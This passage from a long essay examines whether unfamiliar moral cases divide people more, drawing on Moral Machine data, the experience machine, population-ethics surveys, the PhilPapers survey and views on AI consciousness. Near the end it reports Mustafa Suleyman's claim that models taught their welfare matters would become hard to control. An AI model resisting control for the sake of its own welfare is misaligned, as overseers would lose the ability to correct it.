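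Even here, users were far from unanimous, and they were less likely to spare a lone criminal than a lone dog. Some users may not have taken the task seriously. Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, complain of a "video game effect" when people click to decide whether an old woman or an infant dies.

If unusual cases make people waver, as Machery suggests, their answers should also depend on the order and layout of the dilemmas. But the average effects were very similar from a user's first dilemma to the thirteenth, and it made little difference which outcome was on the left. Individuals could still have wavered in ways that cancelled out in the averages. The effects were larger among people who opened a written description of the dilemma, so some of the others may have misread the pictures. If so, people would seem to disagree more than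 they do, although those who opened the description may also have been more careful in general.

### What the averages hide

The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, which means that users preferred the car not to swerve 53% of the time. There are at least three ways to get that result:

- Nearly everyone ignores whether the car swerves and decides on other grounds.
- About half of users always want the car to stay on course, and nearly as many always want it to swerve.
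- Most people slightly prefer that it stay on course, but something else about the dilemma usually matters more to them.

The average effect of swerving would be the same whether everyone ignored it or everyone always chose based on it and split evenly. People would hardly disagree about swerving in the first case and would disagree as much as possible in the second, and the average can't show which is closer to the truth. Results for individual dilemmas would be more informative. The website's design allowed only about 8,300 distinct dilemmas about age, so hundreds of people probably answered a typical one, but the published effects combine them all.

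Nearly half a million users filled in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues divided them by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these divisions produced two groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, but women did so more. A weak average preference therefore doesn't result from opposite preferences between these groups, though it could still hide a split along lines that the survey didn't cover.

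### Ordinary values in an unfamiliar setting

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

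The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and strongest in the Southern cluster. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters, as was the preference for sparing people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

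These are mostly differences in how strongly countries hold the same preference, like the differences over how much worse the push is than the switch. They may look larger than they are. Awad and colleagues rescaled all nine effects to have the same spread across countries before grouping the countries, so a wide gap on the new scale can correspond to a small gap in what people chose.

People in countries whose everyday values are closer to Americans' also tend to judge these crashes more as Americans do. Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's answers were from those of the United States, and compared this with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, which covers ordinary subjects such as family, religion and politics. Across 72 countries, the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.49.

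Narrower comparisons support the same conclusion. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group and the young. The gap between how often people spared executives and how often they spared homeless people was larger in countries with more economic inequality (a correlation of 0.41). People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, perhaps because they see more rule-breaking around them. People could differ in all these ways without any experience of self-driving cars.

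Part of the disagreement about these strange crashes is therefore ordinary disagreement carried over to a new subject. Alexander's account predicts this, because on that account people apply the standards they already have. But the correlation of 0.49, when squared, explains only about a quarter of the variation in countries' ranks. Small samples may also have inflated it. A small sample tends to make a country look further from the United States than it is, so if culturally distant countries had fewer users, the two distances would rise together for that reason alone. The data also can't show whether people disagree more about crashes than about ordinary questions, because nobody asked about both in the same format.

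### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubted that people want cars to prefer some human lives to others. The Moral Machine had no option for treating people equally, so they added one in a survey of 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, with samples meant to resemble the general population. Some participants had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. Others could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

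When forced to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% of people would save women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. Two random people would disagree 22% of the time with two options and about 4% of the time with three, even though a third option leaves more room for disagreement. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more or fewer people.

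The 87.7% also shows that a preference can be common even if it is weak on average. The preference for women was weak on the Moral Machine. But Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer. A Moral Machine user with the same slight preference might have decided by who was jaywalking instead.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the other two options mentioned killing and the equal one did not. An equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second survey, in which the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%),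 but support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over jaywalkers.

The reply by Awad and colleagues also used unpublished data from the website. After their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant no preference. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common choice for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians. This suggests that many people are indifferent to these factors, though fewer than half may have chosen the midpoint. The midpoint was also the most common choice for social status, even though users had tended to spare executives over homeless people in the dilemmas. Most users still leaned towards the young, the law-abiding, the larger group and humans.

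The two sides therefore agree about gender, fitness and status, and disagree mainly about age. Each method could have pushed people towards its own result. The sliders started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving them to neutral. And in a survey, saying that all lives are equal is more respectable than saying that old people should die first.

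Paulo and Bigman later argued that "equal" treatment can mean different things. Two people might both want a car to treat a child and a pensioner equally, but one might want it to stay on course whoever is in front of it, while the other wants it to choose at random. Despite the near-consensus on equality, people could therefore disagree again once engineers asked what to program.

### Who answered, and how realistic the crashes are

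As with the trolley dilemmas, the website's users were not typical of their countries. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education. All the preferences kept the same direction and order, except the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice survey, which used more representative samples, found the same broad pattern. The main preferences therefore probably didn't result from the unusual sample, at least in the United States and Britain, but comparisons between countries are less certain.

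Another objection is that such crashes hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues answer that nobody knows how often they happen, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that carmakers need a rule however rare these crashes are. That is a fair reason to have a rule, but not to give it much attention compared with other driving decisions. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, argues that choices about emergency braking, following distance and how to pass cyclists matter more, because they distribute risk among everyone on the road every day.

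The crashes are exotic because they are rare, so their rarity is not a defect in a study of agreement. The certainty of the outcomes is a more serious problem. Every character on the website is certain to die or survive, and the car is never wrong about who is a child. Awad and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Someone who would spare a child over an adult might decide differently if the car had a one-in-five chance of mistaking a short adult for a child.

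### Ordinary driving

Cecchini and colleagues want researchers to study everyday traffic decisions instead, preferably in virtual reality. They argue that trolley-like crashes are too far from normal life to bring out people's usual moral reactions, and that they leave out the driver's character. Most people would judge a speeding driver differently if they knew he was taking an injured person to hospital than if he had just robbed a bank. Cecchini and colleagues propose describing each case by the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver follows the traffic rules, and what happens as a result.

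*Morality on the road* (2025) tested this scheme with written stories on 274 people who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late in driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Participants rated how acceptable the parent's conduct was from 1 to 10. These were the average ratings:

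| | Stops at the light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Caring parent** | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| **Abusive parent** | 4.7 | 2.9 |

The philosophers who favoured duties, consequences or virtues did not differ significantly from one another in how much weight they gave to the driver's character, the rule or the outcome. The paper takes this as a sign of shared intuitions about traffic, and perhaps of a universal core.

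That conclusion seems too strong. Only 37 of the philosophers leaned towards duties, so the study could easily have missed a difference. More importantly, the paper compares group averages but reports more variation within the groups than between them. For the school story, the version people read and their theoretical leaning together explained only about half of the variation in ratings. Much of the rest must come from people with similar theories who judged the same version differently. The published margins of error imply that ratings of the same kind of story typically lay about two points from the average. In a second story, about driving a cat to the vet, the same factors explained only about 8% of the variation.

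There is no good evidence that people agree more about realistic driving than about crashes. A fair test would need everyday cases that involve as much conflict as the crash cases, such as whether to cross a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room.

### Approving of a car and buying one

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians and wanted others to buy them, but themselves preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

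*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts such questions to language models. In one scenario, you and a family member are in a car on a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can plunge into the river, killing you both, or stay on course and kill the pedestrians. One question is which action is more moral, and another is how likely you would be to buy a car programmed to stay on course.

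This is a social dilemma because each buyer is safest in a car that protects its passengers, but everyone is less safe if all buyers choose one. Suppose that in each crash in a town, a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and that every resident is equally likely to be any of these eleven people. Ten residents die per crash if all cars protect their passengers, but only one dies if all cars save the most lives, so everyone is safer with the second kind of car. But each resident would be safer still if their own car protected them while all the others saved the most lives.

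A survey about what cars should do and a survey about which car to buy could give opposite majorities even if everyone had the same moral view, so the result doesn't show moral disagreement. The same conflict occurs in ordinary cases, since people who approve of a tax may still prefer not to pay it, so the strangeness of the case isn't needed to explain it. Awad and colleagues left relatives out of the Moral Machine partly because this earlier work had found that they made little difference to people's moral preferences. Having family in the car therefore seems to affect what people think is right less than one might expect.

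### Official rules

In 2017 a German ethics commission issued rules for automated driving, at that time the only official guidance on such dilemmas. The table compares them with the public's answers:

| Choice | German rules | Moral Machine users | Survey with an option to treat people equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans come first | Strong preference for humans | Not asked |
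| More lives or fewer | Left open | Strong preference for more | Saving more was the most common answer |
| Young or old | No distinction allowed | Spared the young about three times in four | About 80% for equal treatment |
| Women or men | No distinction allowed | Weak preference for women | About 98% for equal treatment |

Awad and colleagues say that the rule on age clearly clashes with public opinion, and warn of a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that most people would support the rule. Both could be right, since people may endorse equal treatment as a policy and still be outraged by a particular child's death.

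Under the German rules, people who create a traffic risk must also not sacrifice those who have no part in it. If a car with four passengers can avoid a fatal crash only by hitting one person on the pavement, hitting that person would save more lives, but the rule forbids it. The commission had to weigh the same considerations that divide people over the trolley problem.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its own ethical guideline in July 2025. Under the guideline, cars should minimise harm to humans in unavoidable accidents (Wang, 2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*), and this protection covers people both inside and outside the vehicle (Li, 2025, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*). Few people in any of the three clusters would object to either principle. But neither determines whether a car should save a passenger or a pedestrian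 when it can save only one of them.

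## Cases without precedent: experience machines, future populations and digital minds

Self-driving cars exist and sometimes crash, but nobody has lived inside a perfect simulation, chosen how many people a civilisation should contain or moved a mind onto a computer. If strangeness alone makes people disagree, they should disagree more about these three cases than about trolleys or self-driving cars.

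### Plugging in and unplugging

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank and believed they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, which would mean they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The choice is about what makes a life good and needn't involve wronging anyone, but it tests whether people share values in a situation no one has faced.

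Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports that 84% of a group of students turned it down when given Nozick's scenario. Two random students would therefore disagree 27% of the time, slightly less often than two random people in the 42-country data disagree about the trolley switch.

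Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in sunglasses appears at your door one Saturday, explains that your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave small groups of students different descriptions of the life waiting outside. Weijers later tried another version, about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had most of his best experiences in the machine. The table compares the results:

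| Choice | Share choosing reality | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's machine? | 84% | 27% |
| Unplug, to find that you are really in prison? | 13% | 23% |
| Unplug, knowing nothing about the life outside? | 54% | 50% |
| Unplug, to find that you are a rich artist in Monaco? | 50% | 50% |
| Which life should the stranger have from now on? | About 44% | 49% |

All five choices are about equally far from anyone's experience, yet people largely agree about two of them and split almost evenly over the other three. The difference seems to be how many considerations favour each side. In Nozick's version, people who refuse keep reality, their family and the life they know, and give up only pleasure. In the prison version, the only reason to leave is that life outside is real. When the life outside is unknown or pleasant, someone who values both reality and the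 life they have built has to choose between them.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes much of the resistance to Nozick's machine to status quo bias (a preference for whatever one already has) and to a dislike of risk. But people may have good reasons to prefer the life they know. Weijers (2019) tested versions of the scenario designed to find out what people value about the status quo, and concluded that many of them want to return home to the people they love. If so, people who refuse Nozick's machine may be choosing love as well as reality over pleasure, and their refusal can't show how much they care about reality alone.

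Removing distracting details from Nozick's scenario lowered the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points, and asking people to decide for a stranger lowered it by another 12. Dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality brought the total drop to 40 points. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when a pill producing similar experiences replaced the machine. Although the pill is less bizarre, people disagreed about it more, with 50% of random pairs disagreeing about the pill and 41% about the machine. Making the case more familiar removed one reason for refusing and left the other considerations more evenly balanced.

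Some people may also refuse because they don't accept the story's assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses such "imaginative failures". One person might refuse because machines break down, although in the story this one never does. Another might worry about abandoning their children, even if in the story someone will look after them. Both give the same answer as a person who values reality for its own sake, so agreement can be as misleading as disagreement. If everyone believed the machine was perfectly safe, the majority who refuse might well be smaller.

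### How many people should there be?

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked several thousand Americans to make such comparisons in nine online experiments. Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss).

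One question was whether adding one person, either happy (+100) or unhappy (−100), makes a world better or worse. Some participants imagined adding this person to an empty world, and others to a world of 10 billion people at level 0. They answered on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). For the empty world, the average was 5.6 for the happy person and 2.4 for the unhappy one. Over 98% of participants considered the question sensible, although none of them can have faced such a case before.

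Another experiment set the number of people against their average happiness. Participants chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 and one of 100,000 people at a lower level, such as +70. The larger civilisation has far more happiness in total, and the smaller one has more per person. Here are some of the results, with the standard deviation as a measure of how far individual ratings spread out:

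| Question | Average rating (1–7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Add one blissful person to an empty world | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Add one miserable person to an empty world | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 people at +100 or 100,000 at +70, answered quickly | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| The same choice, after reflection | 4.2 | 2.2 |

If equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven ratings, the standard deviation would be 2.0. Opinions about number and average happiness were at least that scattered, while opinions about adding one person mostly fell on the same side. Both questions are extremely strange, but nearly everything people care about favours adding a happy person to an empty world, whereas the larger civilisation is better in one way and worse in another.

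Telling people to think harder moved their average answer towards the larger civilisation but did not bring their answers closer together. Greene's view is that slow reasoning handles unfamiliar problems better than gut reaction. That could still be true, because reasoning may improve people's answers without making them agree.

Bigger numbers didn't reliably increase disagreement either. In a third experiment, participants compared two equally happy or equally miserable civilisations, one ten times the size of the other, and said which they would prefer to exist. As the sizes rose from thousands to billions, the standard deviation of answers about miserable civilisations fell from 2.0 to 1.5, because more people firmly preferred the smaller one. For happy civilisations, it rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0.

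Many people also gave inconsistent answers. Participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a civilisation containing the same people plus 1,000 more at −90. On average they preferred the second, which has slightly higher average happiness but nearly twice as much total misery. Yet when asked in general terms, most said it is bad to create lives not worth living, even if those lives would be less unhappy than the existing average. In the experiment on unhappy populations, 35% of participants gave answers that conflicted in this way. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore depend on which of their own inclinations a question brought out.

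As in the footbridge case, it matters whether people are judging an outcome or bringing it about. When Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a population had to be extremely happy, with the rest in extreme misery, for the world to be better than nothing, the average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which people gave the ratio at which they would push a button to create such a world, and the average was about 100 to 1. The center campaigns for giving priority to suffering, and a few very large answers can inflate an average ratio. Still, Caviola and colleagues also found in preliminary studies that people demanded more happiness when they had to press the button themselves.

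The agreement about adding one person may also be fragile. Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, but most of these participants disagreed. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, the evaluator Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in this result and expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. For example, someone who welcomes one more happy person might care less about adding happy people if they could instead help people who already exist.

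In these experiments, it is also hard to tell moral disagreement from a refusal to accept the story. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the civilisations had several planets and no overcrowding, but some still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. In the experiment on number and average happiness, 159 of 622 people misunderstood level 0, and most of them took it to mean extreme unhappiness. The researchers reasonably left these people out of the main analysis, since they were effectively answering a different question. In the experiment on −100 and −90, the researchers also excluded 67 people who didn't accept that lives below zero are not worth living. Some of them may have meant that a miserable life can still be worth living. That is a common moral view, so excluding them could make people seem to agree more than they do.

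### Philosophers on five strange cases

The public surveys differed in both their respondents and their questions, so it is hard to tell from them whether stranger cases divide people more. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked a single population, professional philosophers, about a series of cases. More than half of the 1,785 respondents worked in the United States. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

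The teletransporter destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter, and mind uploading replaces your brain with a digital emulation. For each, philosophers had to say whether you would survive or die. The table lists the strange cases first, roughly in order of remoteness, followed by three long-running public controversies. The last column excludes philosophers who took neither side.

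| Case | Most common answer | Opposite answer | Other or undecided | Chance that two who took a side disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley switch | Switch: 63% | Don't: 13% | 25% | 28% |
| Footbridge | Don't push: 56% | Push: 22% | 23% | 40% |
| Experience machine | Wouldn't enter: 77% | Would: 13% | 10% | 25% |
| Teletransporter | Death: 40% | Survival: 35% | 26% | 50% |
| Mind uploading | Death: 54% | Survival: 27% | 19% | 45% |
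| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible: 81% | Impermissible: 13% | 6% | 24% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible: 75% | Permissible: 18% | 7% | 31% |
| Eating animals | Permissible: 47% | Impermissible: 40% | 13% | 50% |

Philosophers split more over the teletransporter and mind uploading than over the trolley cases. But of the five cases, they split least over the experience machine, which is at least as far-fetched as the trolley cases. The teletransporter is still the most divisive of the strange cases, and the experience machine the least, if "other" counts as a third answer. Philosophers who took a side also disagreed as much about eating animals, an everyday question, as they did about the teletransporter.

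Except for the experience machine, the strange cases drew more "other" answers than the three controversies. Strangeness might make people less willing to commit themselves, but "other" also included calling the question too unclear, saying there was no fact of the matter and proposing another view, as well as being undecided. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post on the results, 7% said there was no fact of the matter about the teletransporter and 4% said so about uploading. On the trolley switch, some may have chosen "other" because they were asked what one ought to do and thought either choice was allowed.

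A few philosophers reject the thought experiments themselves. On PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, one calls the experience machine question too unclear to answer and describes the Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, as "not possible". The objection is presumably that no rulebook could be big enough. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept that the experience machine has many versions and say that they left readers to fill in the details. They suggest that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter instead of whether one would. Under the wording they used, a philosopher who thinks entering is rational but would be too frightened to do it counts as a no.

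Unlike most of the public, many of these philosophers have taught or written about trolleys and teletransporters, so the cases are not very exotic to them in the sense of being unfamiliar. Lack of practice therefore can't explain their split over the teletransporter. Long familiarity with a strange case evidently doesn't make people agree about it.

Alexander's explanation fits better. In ordinary life, a person's body and mind stay together, so someone who thinks that people are living bodies never has to disagree with someone who thinks that memories and character make them who they are. The teletransporter separates body from mind. On the same survey's general question about personal identity, 44% of philosophers favoured a psychological view, 19% a biological one and 15% the view that identity is some further fact. SelfAwarePatterns also reports that those who expected to survive the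 teletransporter tended to expect to survive uploading, a pattern that guessing would not produce.

### Who or what is conscious?

Whether you would survive uploading isn't itself a moral question, but many moral questions depend on it. Suppose a company sells destructive uploading. Two philosophers who agree completely about killing could disagree about whether the company kills its customers. If they voted differently on a law against the service, a poll would record a moral disagreement, even though they still agree about killing.

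Disagreement about consciousness can have the same effect. The survey asked philosophers which groups have at least some conscious members:

| Group | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3% | 82% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |

Philosophers who took a side on whether flies are conscious split almost evenly, even though flies are familiar to everyone. They agreed about the AI systems of 2020, which were much newer. So familiarity with a creature doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Cats have brains similar to people's and behave as people do when hurt, so they show the usual signs of consciousness. Flies show only some of them. The question about future AI doesn't specify what those systems would be like, so two philosophers who gave opposite answers may have imagined different machines.

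For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in 2024 how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The researchers' median estimates were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and the public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. These medians are fairly close, but they don't show how much people within each group disagreed. People may also answer differently now, because AI has advanced so much since the survey.

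Researchers can try to remove the factual question by telling people to assume that a system is conscious. People still disagree about how to treat it, which suggests that their disagreement is not only about facts. Dreksler and colleagues found both groups divided over whether anyone should create such systems and what rights the systems should have. More people supported protecting the systems' welfare than opposed it, but support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report that 38% of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, while about one in five believed that some AI was already sentient.

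Some of this disagreement is surely moral. A person can accept that a machine suffers and still think humans come first, or that legal rights are the wrong way to protect it. But others may not have accepted the assumption that it suffers. Someone who thinks silicon could never feel pain may keep answering as if it couldn't, just as some of Caviola's participants kept worrying about overcrowding. To separate the two, researchers could ask people how likely they think the system described would be to suffer, and then compare only those who accept that it would.

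Most people imagine the intelligent alien tortured for fun as an animal that screams and tries to escape, so they have little reason to doubt that it suffers. A chatbot can describe pain in perfect English without having a body or nerves, so Sytsma and Machery's two cues may lead to different answers. People are therefore likely to disagree more about the chatbot than about the alien, even though hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots and nobody has met an alien.

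### A ban on cruelty to AI models

A recent dispute between AI companies combines several kinds of disagreement. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models, which took effect on November 12. Business Standard (October 2026) reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

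People who disagree about how to treat AI models presumably agree that tormenting a dog is wrong, and that tormenting a model would be wrong if it could suffer. They disagree about whether it can, which is a factual question, and this could lead them to support opposite policies even if they share the same values. Suppose two people agree on how bad a certain cruelty would be if the victim felt it, but one puts the chance that a model feels it at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The first expects a hundred times as much harm as the second, and might reasonably support a rule that the second thinks pointless.

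But the two could also agree on the probability and still disagree about the ban. One might think that a small chance of suffering justifies a minor precaution, while the other might want good evidence before restricting what customers can do. People have the same disagreement about how to act under uncertainty when they consider pesticides and new medicines. Someone who is sure that models feel nothing could still support the ban because they think practising cruelty is bad for the person who does it.

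Suleyman has since raised a different objection. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, December 2026) reports that he considers it "very dangerous" to protect the welfare of models, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This prediction could be true whether or not models are conscious, so proof that a model could suffer would not necessarily end the dispute. If a model could suffer and the prediction were also right, people would have to weigh the model's suffering against the danger to humans, and those who had always agreed about cruelty might disagree about how to weigh them.

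## Whether strangeness itself makes judgments vary

To find out whether strangeness itself divides people, researchers would have to measure separately how strange each case seems and how hard it is to judge, then check which correlates with disagreement. Psychologists who worry that trolley problems are too silly to reveal much about morality have done part of this work.

### Absurd cases and difficult ones

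Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, wrote 38 dilemmas about real events. In one, you run the French agency for biomedicine in 2007 and must decide whether some hospitals should try a new definition of death. The new definition would provide organs that save many lives, but a few of the people declared dead could have been revived. In the first study, 545 German speakers, mostly students, each judged some of these dilemmas and some of 15 trolley-type ones. They rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate the proposed act was, how absurd the dilemma was and how difficult it was to judge. A second study asked 244 Americans much the same questions.

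People presumably find a judgment hard when they feel torn, so difficulty is a reasonable stand-in for conflict. Across the dilemmas, difficulty was unrelated to absurdity, with a correlation of −0.02 in the first study and 0.00 in the second. In the first study, people found the true stories about killing much less absurd than the trolley-type dilemmas (3.2 against 4.7) but almost as difficult (4.2 against 4.3). So strange dilemmas don't generally leave people feeling more torn than realistic ones.

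The German speakers found the footbridge dilemma the most absurd of all 53, but also one of the easier ones to judge. Their average rating for the appropriateness of the push was only 2.3. An average that low means at most 32% of them chose a rating above the midpoint, so they can't have split evenly on the dilemma they found most absurd.

The published tables give only averages, so they don't show whether the absurd cases divided people more overall. But Körner and Deutsch have posted their raw data, so anyone could calculate how much the ratings of each dilemma vary and test whether absurdity or difficulty predicts that variation. This would be a fairly direct test of the question and would take little work. It wouldn't cover easy cases such as the tortured alien, because every story in the set is a dilemma.

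### Doubting the story

Strangeness does seem to affect which verdict people give. In *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019) gave 417 people plausible or implausible versions of the same dilemmas, with the same acts and stated consequences. People who read the implausible versions were more likely to stick to the moral rule instead of breaking it for a better outcome. In the two later studies by Körner and Deutsch, participants also approved less of the proposed act in dilemmas they found absurd or implausible.

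One explanation is that people don't fully believe the story. Someone who thinks a man's body has a one in five chance of stopping a trolley headed for five people expects the push to save one life on average, while killing the man. That person can refuse to push without caring any less about saving lives than someone who believes the story. If readers doubt a story to different degrees, they may give opposite verdicts even though they have the same values.

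Readers do seem to vary in this way. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, told French participants about a doctor who could take oxygen or antibiotics from one patient to treat five others. The story said that the five would be saved, but when participants were asked how probable this was, their average answer was only 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6. Individual answers typically differed from that average by about a point and a half. In a second experiment, a version that guaranteed a "100% probability" of success raised the average only to 4.9, and answers varied about as much as before.

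The second experiment, with 320 students, also separately varied the story's setting and how plausible the plan was. The story took place during either the Covid-19 pandemic or an outbreak of bacteria in a city's water, and the sacrifice seemed either more or less likely to work and to be the only option. Participants found the pandemic version more realistic, but the setting made no difference to their answers. A more plausible plan made them more willing to carry out the sacrifice themselves, though not more likely to judge it appropriate.

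Plausibility hardly affected how much people differed. When Carron and colleagues averaged each person's judgment and willingness to act, the standard deviation across people was 1.20 for the plausible plan and 1.22 for the implausible one. This suggests that an implausible plan can change the average answer without making people more divided. But both settings were hospitals short of supplies, so the experiment provides little evidence about bizarre cases.

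If implausibility mainly makes people more likely to follow the rule, it should work like any other reason against a sacrifice. It should increase disagreement where most people approve of the sacrifice and reduce it where most already object.

### Oxygen tanks and fire engines

A larger difference between settings appeared in an American experiment from May 2020, when shortages in hospitals were in the news every day. Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19*, asked 487 people about sending an oxygen tank to several Covid patients instead of one, or a fire engine to a larger house fire instead of a smaller one. In some versions, the tank or engine was still on its way to the smaller group. In others, it was already in use there, so someone would have to take it away. The table shows how many people favoured saving the larger group in the first case they read, and how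 often two random respondents would disagree:

| | Covid: favour the larger group | Covid: chance of disagreement | House fire: favour the larger group | House fire: chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect help on its way | 87% | 23% | 65% | 46% |
| Withdraw help already in use | 53% | 50% | 64% | 46% |

In the first row, people agreed much more about the hospital than about the fire. If this happened because the pandemic had made the hospital case more familiar, they should have agreed more about the hospital in the second row too. They didn't, although the difference in that row could be chance.

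It's also unclear which setting was stranger. Kneer and Hannikainen regarded the hospital dilemmas as more realistic but, as Carron and colleagues point out, didn't ask participants whether they agreed. House fires aren't exotic either. People may also have thought that a second fire engine could come, or that a patient already on oxygen has a claim to keep it, while a burning house has no such claim to a fire engine. Either thought would make the dilemmas differ in the conflict as well as the setting.

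In another study, Kneer and Hannikainen compared 906 people in parts of the United States with high and low infection rates. People in harder-hit counties were more likely to know someone who had been in hospital with Covid, but their average verdicts on the oxygen cases were no different. Few studies test the effect of personal experience rather than how realistic a story sounds, and here experience seems not to have affected the average verdicts. The comparison doesn't show whether people in harder-hit counties agreed more with one another.

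None of these experiments does all three of the following: vary strangeness and conflict independently, confirm that it has done so, and report how much people disagreed. The Nicaraguan comparison of trolleys with cattle stampedes has the right design, but its samples were very small. The direct evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that strangeness by itself makes people disagree more, but it is too limited to rule out a modest effect.

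### Do different groups react differently to odd cases?

Experimental philosophers have collected much more evidence on the related question of whether groups differ in their reactions to odd cases. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher at Yale, thinks they differ surprisingly little. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants in which unexpected patterns found in one group also appeared in others, or earlier reports of group differences failed to replicate.

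One of these patterns concerns side effects. When someone doesn't care about a side effect of their action, adults are more likely to say they caused it intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful. In a story used in a study of children, a boy, Andy, brings home a frog, knowing that this will make his friend Janine either happy or upset, and not caring which. Children start to understand at about four that Andy doesn't care, and at that age they already say more often that he upset her on purpose than that he pleased her on purpose, probably without having been taught to.

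Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that found differences by culture, age, gender, personality, style of thinking and other factors. They report more than 40 million participants in total, but acknowledge that three huge studies make this figure misleading. Nearly all of the total comes from the Moral Machine, whose 39.6 million decisions they seem to have counted as participants. The other 97 studies have more than 93,000 participants.

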